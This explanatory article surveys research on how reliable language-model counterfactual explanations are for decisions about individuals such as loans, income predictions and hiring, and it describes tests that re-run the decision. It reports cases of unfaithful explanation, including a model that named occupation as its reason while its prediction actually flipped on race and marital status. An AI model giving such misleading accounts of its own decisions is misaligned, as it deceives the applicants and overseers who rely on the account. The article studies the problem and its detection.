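# Reliability of language model counterfactual explanations for decisions about individuals

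## What a counterfactual explanation of a decision claims

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain facts about the case had been different. A bank or an employer can use one to tell a rejected applicant what kept them from getting the loan or the job. Language models can now write these explanations, both for their own decisions and for those made by other systems.

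Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her, "With a higher income you would have been approved." This is true only if the bank's procedure would have approved an otherwise identical application at some income above hers. If the bank would have refused her at any income because of a recent bankruptcy, the statement is false, even if her income is low and counted against her.

### A loan decided on two factors

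*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a simple example of a lender that looks at two factors, annual salary and bank balance. A factor is one item of information about the person that the decision can use. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, so the lender refuses.

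The lender's formula is a decision function, meaning anything that turns a person's record into a decision. A decision function can be a set of written rules, a scoring model fitted to past loans, or a language model with a fixed prompt. Every possible applicant can be plotted as a point on a chart with salary on the horizontal axis and balance on the vertical axis. The points with a total of exactly $225,000 form a straight line sloping downwards. This line is the decision boundary, which separates the records that get one decision from those that get the other.

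Our applicant can cross the decision boundary with a salary of $100,000 and her present balance, with a balance of $30,000 and her present salary, or with some combination of changes to both. "With a salary of $100,000 you would have been approved" is therefore true, but it would be false with $90,000. "With a higher income you would have been approved" is also true, but an applicant who relied on it and reapplied after a raise to $80,000 would be rejected again.

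*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) reserves "counterfactual" for the altered record and "counterfactual explanation" for the plain-language sentence describing the change. The difference matters because a decision function accepts only records, so someone has to put a number on "a higher income" before anyone can test it.

### From possible worlds to loan records

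The standard philosophical account of such sentences comes from David Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. Roughly, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in those most like the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) cites a 1968 version by Robert Stalnaker and an earlier statement of the idea from 1964. Considering only the most similar worlds excludes irrelevant changes, so when we ask what a higher income would have done for the applicant, we don't also imagine her ten years older and free of debt.

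The phrase "most like" is the weak part of this account. Lewis proposed relying on our ordinary sense of overall similarity, and critics responded with many counterexamples. Similarity depends on what one is comparing. New York and San Francisco, according to the encyclopedia, are alike in cost of living but quite unlike in topography. The same problem arises with loan records because their fields are measured in different units, so it is unclear whether $5,000 of salary is a bigger change than six months of employment.

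*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied the idea of the closest possible world to automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. Explaining a modern scoring model's internals is difficult because they can consist of millions of interacting variables, which tell a layperson very little, and companies would rather not publish them. A counterfactual avoids this problem by describing how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. Wachter et al. wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before trying again.

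Their method is a search. It holds the scoring model fixed and looks for an altered record x′ that gets the desired score while staying close to the real record x. For closeness they suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where xₖ is the person's value on factor k and MADₖ is that factor's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies from person to person. Dividing by it puts dollars and months on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few factors, which people find easier to follow.

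Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For Black students, the counterfactuals changed both the exam score and race, which showed that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

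A search like this tests each candidate on the decision function, so it returns only counterfactuals that change the decision. A language model can write a counterfactual without anyone having run the altered record to check whether the decision changes.

### Who decides and who explains

How much a language model must know to give a correct counterfactual depends on its relation to the decision. In the simplest case, the model makes the decision and then explains it, producing a self-generated counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with seven models. One task was to judge from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible records, so the researchers could test a model on all of them, map its entire decision boundary,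 and compare its explanations with the map.

A model that gives a counterfactual explanation of its own decision has to predict its answer to a different input, which is called self-prediction. Although the model is the decision function, producing an answer for one record does not produce its answers for others. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while looking for counterfactuals in a house-price task. The model repeatedly referred to the boundary of some external model that it could not examine, and did not address whether the change would flip its own answer. Thirty samples from a single 2025 model are thin evidence, and written-out reasoning may not match the computation behind it.

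A language model can also explain the decision of a separate system whose rules it has in front of it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this on rules for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and on rules that control access to software. The prompt contained the request, the decision, the text of the policy and a sentence on how its rules combine. The model has to work out what the rules would give for an altered record, including finding every rule that blocks the applicant, but it doesn't need self-knowledge. Under the public housing rules, a family that has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home would still not qualify with lower assets, because it owns the home.

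Scoring models are harder to put in a prompt than rules are, so the language model often gets a table of how far each factor pushed this applicant's score up or down. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an imagined loan refusal in which a credit score of 580 contributed −0.35 and length of employment +0.10. The language model in the example replies that the outcome with a higher income would still depend on how the other factors interact with it. This is correct, because contributions describe the current record and in general don't determine the score that a different record would get. To give a definite counterfactual, the language model would need the scoring formula or the ability to run it.

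A language model can explain a decision it has no way to inspect, having seen only the applicant's record and the refusal. Suppose an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. One lender would approve the same applicant with a salary of $100,000, while another requires a balance of $40,000 whatever the salary. Both refuse the applicant, so the model sees the same record and the same refusal in either case, yet "with a salary of $100,000 you would have been approved" is true only of the first lender. A more capable model can make a better guess about what lenders usually want, but nothing it has received shows which rule this lender applied.

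*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well language models identify the factors behind a scoring model's output depends heavily on the prompt. The study used 39,239 past loans from the online lender LendingClub, with 24 factors per applicant, to build two scoring models of default risk. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then listed the factors that mattered most for individual applicants. When the prompt supplied the correct ranking, the language models almost always kept the right set of top factors. Without it, their lists generally agreed poorly with the scoring models. Worked examples in the prompt helped with the logistic regression but not consistently with XGBoost.

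Geng and colleagues tested language models that are no longer the strongest available, and they measured rankings of importance rather than counterfactuals. But a model that can't identify which factors mattered has little basis for determining which change would have reversed the outcome. The experiment also used old loans, so it is evidence about a proposed use in lending, not about any particular bank's practice.

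### The altered record and the changed person

"With a higher income you would have been approved" has two readings, and one can be true while the other is false. It may mean that the same procedure would have approved the applicant if her record had shown a higher income and everything else had stayed the same. Or it may mean that she would be approved if she actually raised her income and reapplied.

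Wachter and her co-authors had the altered record in mind. Their definition holds all other variables constant, and they state that it requires no knowledge of causes. Holding them constant is reasonable for one purpose they give, helping people find errors in their data, because correcting an applicant's mistyped salary changes nothing else about her.

A real raise often changes other factors besides income. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the applicant's balance, her total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and she gets the loan. If only the income in her record changed, she would need $100,000. A raise can also help less than the explanation suggests. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers income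 and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job increases her income but has less time with her employer, so the lender may refuse her again.

A counterfactual explanation may also no longer hold by the time the person acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that advises a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She expects to save $5,000 a year and plans to reapply at 34. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the bank suggested would do no harm. Extra savings never hurt an applicant to the two-factor lender, because its boundary is straight. But a scoring model built from many decision trees can have an irregular boundary, so saving more than recommended can get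 her refused again. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies.

Re-running a decision can settle the claim about the altered record, but the claim about the person is partly a forecast of her life and the bank's future conduct. A refused applicant will naturally understand the explanation as a claim about her. If that claim is wrong, people may spend time and effort on the change and then receive the same refusal, as VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*.

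### True accounts and plausible ones

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited occupation as the dominant factor. When researchers changed the person's race from white to Black and marital status from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the model reversed its prediction. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is favourable overall to models' self-explanations, presents this as a highly misleading example. The case illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is. Because both factors changed at once, it also doesn't show which one caused the reversal.

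Most readers would accept the explanation because occupation is a good reason to expect a high income. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is about models' accounts of human decisions, calls for separate evidence that a rationale is coherent and that it tracks what generated the decision. In credit, where applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to a reason, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that an ungrounded rationale is dangerous because its fluency makes it more persuasive than the correct one. Language models write fluently with or without the facts, so a checker should not count fluency in an explanation's favor.

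Even a true counterfactual describes only inputs and outputs. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often propose edits that change their own decisions. But it concludes that such edits are evidence of what a model relies on and should not be treated as direct access to its internal reasoning. This limitation may hardly matter to the refused applicant, who wants to know what would have got her the loan, but it matters more to someone investigating whether the lender discriminates.

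### The questions to ask, in order

A checker first has to establish which system made the decision and how much of that system the explaining model had access to. The checker must also be able to rerun the decision function under the original conditions and turn the explanation into a definite altered record. The first question below is whether the altered record gets the other decision. This question is the most basic and takes the least work to answer, and if the answer is no, there is little point in asking whether the change was larger than necessary.

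1. Does the altered record, submitted afresh, get the other decision?
2. Would a smaller change have been enough?
3. Do the decision and the explanation stay the same when someone asks again, rewords the case or reorders its details?
4. Do the factors in the explanation really affect the decision, and do any that it leaves out affect it too?
5. With the stated reason gone, does some other reason still call for a refusal?
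6. If the person actually makes the change and reapplies, does the refusal turn into an approval?

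## Asking a model for a counterfactual and re-running the decision

The first check on a counterfactual explanation is to re-run the decision on the altered record, which with a language model requires only sending prompts. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) developed this test for language models' explanations of their own answers, and later studies have mostly kept its form.

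The researchers illustrate the method with a job application. They give Llama 2, a language model from Meta, a candidate's résumé and ask whether the candidate is a good fit for a senior software engineering job. It answers no. They then ask it to edit the résumé, by five words or fewer, so that its answer would be yes, and it changes a bachelor's degree in biology to one in computer science. When the researchers ask the original question about the edited résumé in a new conversation, the model answers yes.

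### The three steps

For a loan, the procedure looks like this:

1. Send the model the decision prompt with the applicant's record, and save the decision.
2. Ask the model to change the record so that it would get the other decision.
3. Open a new conversation, send the decision prompt from step 1 word for word with the altered record in place of the original, and compare the answer with the decision requested in step 2.

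If the two match, the counterfactual is valid. Over N cases the validity rate is

validity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ]

where f is the decision function, x′ᵢ is the altered record in case i, tᵢ is the requested decision, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Some studies count any change of answer, f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ), as a success. With two possible decisions that is the same thing. But if a bank can approve, refuse or refer an application to a loan officer, an altered record may move from "refuse" to "refer", which is a change but not the approval that the explanation promised.

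The requested decision has to be the opposite of what the model actually decided. Madsen and colleagues instead requested the opposite of the correct answer to each test question. If the model wrongly calls a positive film review negative, and the researcher then asks for an edit that makes it negative, the model can pass the test by returning the review unchanged. They avoided this problem by discarding every case that the model had got wrong. A lender can't do that, because a loan application usually comes with no correct answer, so the lender should request the opposite of the decision in step 1.

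If a separate system made the decision, the altered record must go to that system in step 3. Asking the language model whether the system would now approve only tests whether the language model's answers are consistent with each other. The system must also be unchanged since the original decision. Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 partly because their providers update them often, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce. A bank that rents its model from such a provider has the same problem if the model changes between the refusal and the re-run.

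A single re-run can show whether a counterfactual is correct only if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that this kind of test is sound only for deterministic models, and proposes extending it to models whose answers vary. Most experimenters set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. A bank that runs its model at a higher temperature should re-run the decision more than once at that same temperature.

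If the model says yes to the edited résumé, a computer science degree was enough to change the decision with everything else unchanged, though other changes might have worked too. If the model still says no, its explanation was false, but Madsen and colleagues note that another prompt or another attempt might have produced a true one. They still treat even one ordinary wording that produces false explanations as a serious problem, because most users will not try six wordings and an applicant may receive only the false explanation.

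### Wording the request

The simplest prompt for step 2 requests a changed record without specifying what to change. In a two-stage alternative, the model first names the passages or factors that led to its decision, then edits only those. For a refused loan, it might first name the account balance and then raise it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared these two requests on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether a film review is positive or negative and, in a second task, whether one sentence follows from another (inference). Naming the passages first produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Its edits also had the most overlap, again in 15 combinations, with passages that people had marked as evidence.

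These tidier edits were not more reliable. According to the study's text, the two-stage request lowers the share of edits that reverse the model's answer, but the results in its table are more mixed. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the share is 63% with the two-stage request and 62% with the simple one. For the largest Qwen model it fell from 94% to 83% on film reviews, while for the largest Llama model it rose from 82% to 89%. A lender has no general reason to prefer either wording and would have to try both on its own model. It should not trust the two-stage version more just because the edits look like ones a person would make.

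The request can also name the desired decision ("so that the application is approved") or just ask for the opposite of the present one. This made little difference to Llama 2 in experiments by Madsen and colleagues when there were two possible answers, but it seems to matter more when there are several. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had three small models sort 200 food recall notices into six classes of hazard, such as biological, chemical or allergens. They then asked for a version that would flip the model's assessment, without naming a new class. Llama 3 often found the important word but replaced it with another hazard from the same class, for instance salmonella with E. coli, so the notice stayed in the biological class. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming the target class could help, though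 they did not test this. For a loan, this would mean asking for a record that the bank would approve, rather than one that it would treat differently.

The output format determines whether step 3 is possible. Without a fixed format, a model may describe the change in general terms, add commentary, or decline. In the food recall experiment, Google's Gemma models sometimes put the decisive word in bold and changed nothing else. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* had the models put only the edited text between two fixed tags, so that a program could extract and resubmit it. For a record with named fields, the equivalent is to require the model to return every field in the original order. A checker can then submit the record unedited and easily see whether the model has altered anything it did not mention. However, the re-run then tests only the altered record, not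 the sentence the applicant will read.

### Results for decisions about people

Most experiments with this test do not involve decisions about individuals. Madsen and colleagues used a résumé as an example, but ran their experiments on film reviews, questions about short stories, and inference between passages. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) is the closest study to loans and job applications. They tested seven models on six datasets, with both kinds of request and at temperatures of 0 and 0.5.

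Two of the six datasets concern people, and the other four cover sentiment, mathematics and inference. DiscrimEval consists of 70 hypothetical scenarios that each require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. FolkTexts turns census records into text, from which the model predicts the person's income bracket. DiscrimEval is closer to a real refusal because its answers grant or deny something. The people in FolkTexts aren't applying for anything, but their records resemble the rows of fields a lender would use.

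Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report how often the model writes a counterfactual when asked and how much of the text it changes. They also report validity, the share of those counterfactuals that get the requested answer in a fresh conversation, and the same share with the earlier conversation still in context.

On FolkTexts, with the same task and the same kind of test, validity ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Gemma 9B scored 0% (the number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts), but it wrote a counterfactual in only 0.2% of cases, so the figure rests on almost no attempts. Llama 8B was next lowest at 6%, meaning its explanations were nearly always false. Llama 70B reached 67%, so a third of its explanations were false.

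Validity counts only the counterfactuals a model writes, so it can make a model look more useful than it is. If a model answers half of the requests and 90% of its answers are right, it gives a true explanation to 45% of the people who asked. A lender therefore needs the product of the two rates.

Combining the two directions of change can also hide poor results in one of them. If a model is tested on 90 approvals and 10 refusals, and correctly identifies changes that would reverse all 90 approvals but only 3 of the refusals, its overall validity is 93%, but its validity for refused applicants is 30%. A lender testing its own model should compute validity on refusals alone.

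Counterfactual explanations may not be useful even if 100% of them are valid. For example, a model could reach 100% validity by changing every low earner into a surgeon with a doctorate. Evaluations therefore also need to measure how far each change exceeds the smallest one that would alter the decision.

### What the earlier conversation does to the result

When Llama 70B could still see the earlier conversation, its validity on FolkTexts rose from 67% to 99%. The 67% figure is the one to quote, because the earlier conversation contains a request for a record that would get the opposite answer, followed by the model's attempt to supply one. The model can infer the expected answer from this and give it, whatever the altered record says about the person. Madsen and colleagues had warned of this problem, which is why their test requires a new conversation.

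In a fresh conversation, 33 of every 100 counterfactuals failed, but only one failed when the model could see the earlier conversation. At least 32 of the 33 false explanations must therefore have passed when the model could see what it had been asked for. A bank that checked its explanations in the same conversation would miss nearly all of its errors. Applicants would discover them when they reapplied, because the model would assess the new application without seeing the earlier conversation.

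On DiscrimEval, leftover conversation often lowered validity. For Llama 70B, validity fell from 90% to 77%. This may be because the model sometimes sticks to the answer it has already given, although the percentages alone aren't enough to confirm that. With only 70 scenarios, the fall amounts to about nine cases, and the margin of sampling error alone is roughly 7 points for the first figure and 10 for the second. The direction of the effect is therefore much less certain on DiscrimEval than on FolkTexts.

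A re-run that keeps the earlier conversation in the prompt tests a different decision function from the one that refused the applicant, whichever way that conversation shifts the result. Notes that a chat product carries from one conversation into the next would have the same effect, so a checker should switch off any such memory before the re-run.

Steps 1 and 2, however, can share a conversation without contaminating the result, as long as step 3 starts a new one. The model then sees its own decision while it writes the counterfactual. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also tested this setup, which produced the highest share of reversed answers in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On average, the share rose only slightly, from 62% with the simple request in a separate conversation to 65%. Some models changed more on film reviews, where Llama 8B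 rose from 80% to 97% and the largest Qwen model fell from 94% to 85%.

### Larger models

In most comparisons between two models of the same family in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tables, the larger model has the higher validity. On FolkTexts, for example, validity is 67% for Llama 70B and 6% for Llama 8B. In their text, however, they remark that smaller models do better.

The effect of size is clearest in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. These are the shares of counterfactuals that reversed the model's own answer with the simple request:

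| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across both tasks and all the ways of asking, each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Size was only weakly related to how close the edits stayed to the original, so larger models did not achieve this by rewriting more of the text. The 12 points are an average over a range that starts near zero, and a model already above 90% can't gain that much from another doubling. Qwen 72B, which is more than twice the size of Qwen 32B, scored two points higher on film reviews and one point lower on inference.

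The much stronger models of late 2026 probably do better than these, but film reviews are a poor guide to how much better they do on loans. The words that make a review negative are common knowledge, so a model that changes "dull" to "engaging" will probably reverse its answer, even if it has no information specific to its own behaviour. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point, that a model that imitates human judgement well enough, both when it classifies and when it edits, will pass the test without any ability to predict its own behaviour.

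Common sense helps a model less when a record is made of numbers, because the model can't use it to work out the salary at which its own decision would change. This may partly explain why Llama 8B's counterfactuals reversed its answers on 80% of film reviews but only 6% of census records. The two figures come from different studies with different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

A counterfactual can also pass the test when the decision it explains is bad. An example in the prompts of *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* shows this by accident. The model is asked whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside", and the answer given, yes, is wrong. The edit changes the animal to a cat, and the answer becomes no. The counterfactual is valid and truthfully describes a mistaken judgement. Likewise, a bank may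 give an applicant a true account of a refusal it should never have issued.

### Plausible explanations and repeated attempts

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it agrees with what a person would have said, without being valid. Randl and colleagues asked three small models which words in a food recall notice had mattered most, and the models tended to pick the words that human experts had marked. Yet the models' counterfactuals for the same notices reversed the classification in only 11% of cases for Gemma 2B, 29% for Llama 8B and 41% for Gemma 7B. On film reviews, the two larger models reached 94% and 95%. A reader who judged the models by the words they picked would have expected them to do well on both tasks.

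*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up study, extended the work to models of up to 70 billion parameters and a third classification task, and the gap remained. It also offers a remedy, which is to raise the temperature so that the model writes varied counterfactuals, re-run the decision on each, and keep one that changes the decision. The paper includes a formula for estimating how many attempts this takes. In its experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that scores how much each part of the input contributed to an answer.

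If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one valid counterfactual in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes six attempts at a success rate of 41%, and 26 attempts at 11%. Real attempts are not independent, because some cases are harder than others. An applicant whose record lies far from the decision boundary may have a much lower chance than average on every attempt, and 26 failures for her would not prove that no valid counterfactual exists.

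Re-running the decision is what makes these explanations reliable, and the model only has to supply candidates. Searches that use no language model work in much the same way. This suits an applicant, who needs a true explanation and isn't affected by how many false ones were discarded first. Someone who wants to know whether the model can explain its own decisions should look at its first attempts, because every explanation that survives the filter is valid by construction. First attempts also matter for a bank that uses the filter in testing but lets its model answer applicants directly in a chat, since those applicants receive unfiltered answers.

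## Measuring whether the change is larger than needed

A valid counterfactual can change far more than is needed to flip the decision. Suppose a language model estimates that a 30-year-old woman with a high school diploma earns less than $50,000 a year, and says it would have put her above that figure if she had a doctorate and were 50. Even if running the model again with those changes confirms this, she still doesn't know whether a bachelor's degree or a year of college would have been enough, or whether her age mattered at all. If a lender gave her this kind of explanation, she might think a doctorate was required and give up.

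A counterfactual just across the decision boundary is more informative than one further past it. If it is the smallest change that works, the person receiving it also learns that every smaller change would fail. To check whether a counterfactual is the smallest, one needs to measure the size of a change and know the smallest change that would have worked.

### Gower's distance

Mayne and colleagues measured changes with Gower's distance, which dates from 1971. Like the distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed, it puts different units on a common scale, but it divides by a factor's full range instead of its typical variation:

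d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / Rₖ

Here p is the number of factors, and Rₖ is the highest possible value of factor k minus the lowest. For an unordered factor, such as sex, the term is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. The result ranges from 0 for identical records to 1 for records at opposite extremes on every factor.

Education levels have an order but no natural unit. The study's appendix replaces each level of such a factor with its rank and treats the rank as a number. In the income task, the 24 education levels run from no schooling (1) to a doctorate (24), so the range is 23. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79.

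In an invented example, the model proposes age 40 and a bachelor's degree (level 21) for the 30-year-old with a regular high school diploma (level 16). The age term is 10/79 = 0.127 and the education term is 5/23 = 0.217, so the distance, which is their average, is about 0.17. The doctorate at age 50 would have a distance of 0.30. If one more level of education would have been enough at her present age, the smallest sufficient change has a distance of (0 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.02. The distance to a bachelor's degree at 40 is therefore about 0.15 larger than necessary.

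Ranking the levels makes every step count the same, so going from kindergarten to first grade is as large a change as going from a bachelor's degree to a master's. The level directly above the regular diploma is the GED, which people earn by exam in place of a diploma, so the "smallest sufficient change" in this example would barely add to her education. One level also counts as much as 3.4 years of age, because the measure divides age differences by a range of 79 years and level differences by a range of 23. If the ages ran from 18 to 65, a ten-year change would add 10/47 = 0.213 to the sum instead of 0.127. The measure also treats becoming ten years younger as the same size of change as becoming ten years older. A lender that adopts it has to choose the ranges deliberately and should not read the result as a measure of effort.

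Anyone who implements this measure should use the last formula in the appendix, given above. The general formula before it is called a distance but computes a similarity, so identical records score 1.

### Excess distance and exact match

The minimal counterfactual x* is the record closest to the original among all those that get the other decision:

x* = the record z with the smallest d(x, z) for which f(z) = t

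As before, f is the decision function and t is the requested decision. Several records may tie for closest. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual x′ is how much further it lies from the original than the minimal one:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

In the example, the excess distance was 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15. Mayne and colleagues average this distance over valid counterfactuals only, since an altered record that never crosses the boundary has not overshot it. They also report exact match, the share of all records for which the model finds a minimal counterfactual.

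Mean excess distance means little without the validity rate, because the average leaves out counterfactuals that fail to change the decision. For example, a model that always proposes the smallest possible step may succeed when the original record is right beside the boundary, where its excess distance is zero. The step fails for every other record, but those failures are not counted. The model's mean excess distance would therefore look perfect even if nearly all of its explanations were false. Exact match avoids this problem, but it gives no credit to a counterfactual that misses the minimum by one year of age.

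### Two prompts on complete datasets

Finding the minimal counterfactual for certain requires knowing the model's decision on every possible record, so Mayne and colleagues built small datasets. Besides the 1,920 combinations of age and education, they used 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients. The models had to judge whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million from its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers compared each explanation with the model's own decisions, so it didn't matter whether those decisions were correct.

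The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After each decision, the researchers continued the conversation with one of two prompts. In the free prompt, they listed the values each factor could take and asked for a revised record that would have received the other answer. In the minimal prompt, they also asked for the smallest change necessary, told the model to land just on the other side of its own decision boundary, and explained how to compute Gower's distance. To check validity, they looked up the model's decision on the revised record, which they had already collected in a separate conversation.

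These are the results for income:

| Model | Validity, free | Validity, minimal | Excess distance, free | Excess distance, minimal | Exact match, free | Exact match, minimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 3% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% | 11% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 7% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 20% | 4% |
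| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 67% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 10% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 16% | 31% |
| o3 | 100% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4% | 26% |

With the free prompt, 97% of the counterfactuals were valid on average, but the mean excess distance was about 0.13, which is equivalent to overshooting by nearly six education levels if age stays the same. With the minimal prompt, validity fell to 36%. A lender that added "make the smallest change necessary" to its prompt to get more useful explanations could therefore end up with mostly false ones.

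The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Average validity fell from 96% to 20% on house prices and from 98% to 27% on heart disease. The overshoot with the free prompt was also larger on these tasks. o3 reached an excess distance of 0.42 on house prices and 0.50, half the span of the dataset, on heart disease. Across all models and tasks, exact matches averaged 2.9% with the free prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. On income, both DeepSeek models found the minimal counterfactual less often with the minimal prompt than with the free one.

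The low excess distances under the minimal prompt are partly a selection effect. Mayne and colleagues observed that the models usually made a small edit regardless of the record, and that the edit worked when the record was near the boundary. The valid counterfactuals therefore come disproportionately from records near the boundary. A bank that looked only at these would conclude that its model could locate the boundary accurately.

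Validity with the free prompt is 97%, compared with 67% for a Llama model of the same size in the census experiment by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. The income task is based on the same census task but keeps only two of its factors, and the prompt lists every permitted value. This makes an extreme record much easier to construct, so 97% is probably too high an estimate for a full loan application.

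### Where the models put their answers

Much of the overshoot came from models giving nearly the same answer for different people or houses. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A house one bathroom short of the threshold could get the same explanation as a tiny one-bedroom house. On heart disease, 34% of o3's answers were the most extreme record in one direction or the other.

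For income, the models avoided extreme values, possibly because earnings don't rise steadily with age. When it had to produce a high earner, Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree. The study illustrates its design with a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade. The free prompt yields a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree, which crosses the decision boundary. The minimal prompt yields a 55-year-old with a sixth-grade education, which doesn't. The 65-year-old couldn't act on either answer, because both require him to be younger.

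A lender can check for this pattern without computing distances by collecting a few hundred explanations and counting how many different altered records they contain. If most refused applicants are given the same altered record, the explanations describe a good applicant in general and give little information about each person's own case.

### Whether the result depends on the set-up

Mayne and colleagues varied the distance measure, the wording and the temperature to test whether the trade-off depended on any of them. The distance measures they tried were the one from Wachter and colleagues, a similar one based on standard deviations, and one that compares the meaning of the two records as text. Llama 3.3 70B had 100% validity with the free prompt in every case, and 12% to 13% with the minimal prompt under these three measures.

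The comparison appears to contain a mistake, because its caption refers to house prices but its figures for Gower's distance match those for income in the full results. On house prices, Llama's validity with the minimal prompt was 10%, not 15%, and its excess distance with the free prompt was 0.41, not 0.14. Validity falls sharply with either set of figures, so the conclusion about the trade-off still holds, but the comparison's excess distances are not safe to quote for a particular task.

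o3 wrote twenty differently worded versions of each prompt, and none led Llama to produce counterfactuals that were both valid and close to minimal. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed little on average. On income, average validity with the minimal prompt fell from 36% to 34%, although Gemma's fell from 50% to 37%. The tests of distance and wording used only Llama, which was among the weaker models under the minimal prompt, so they are better evidence about Llama than about the other six models.

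### Three possible causes

One possible explanation for the failures is that the models have no stable decision boundary to describe. If a model's decision about a 45-year-old with an associate's degree changes with the phrasing of the question, an explanation that correctly described its earlier decisions may fail when tested again. To test this, the researchers had o3 write fifty versions of the income question and ran Llama on every record with each version, at temperature 1. Llama's decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had failed, 91.4% failed under all fifty versions. Even if all the others counted as successes, Llama's validity on income would rise only from 15% to about 22%. Instability therefore accounts for a small part of the failures, at least for this model and task.

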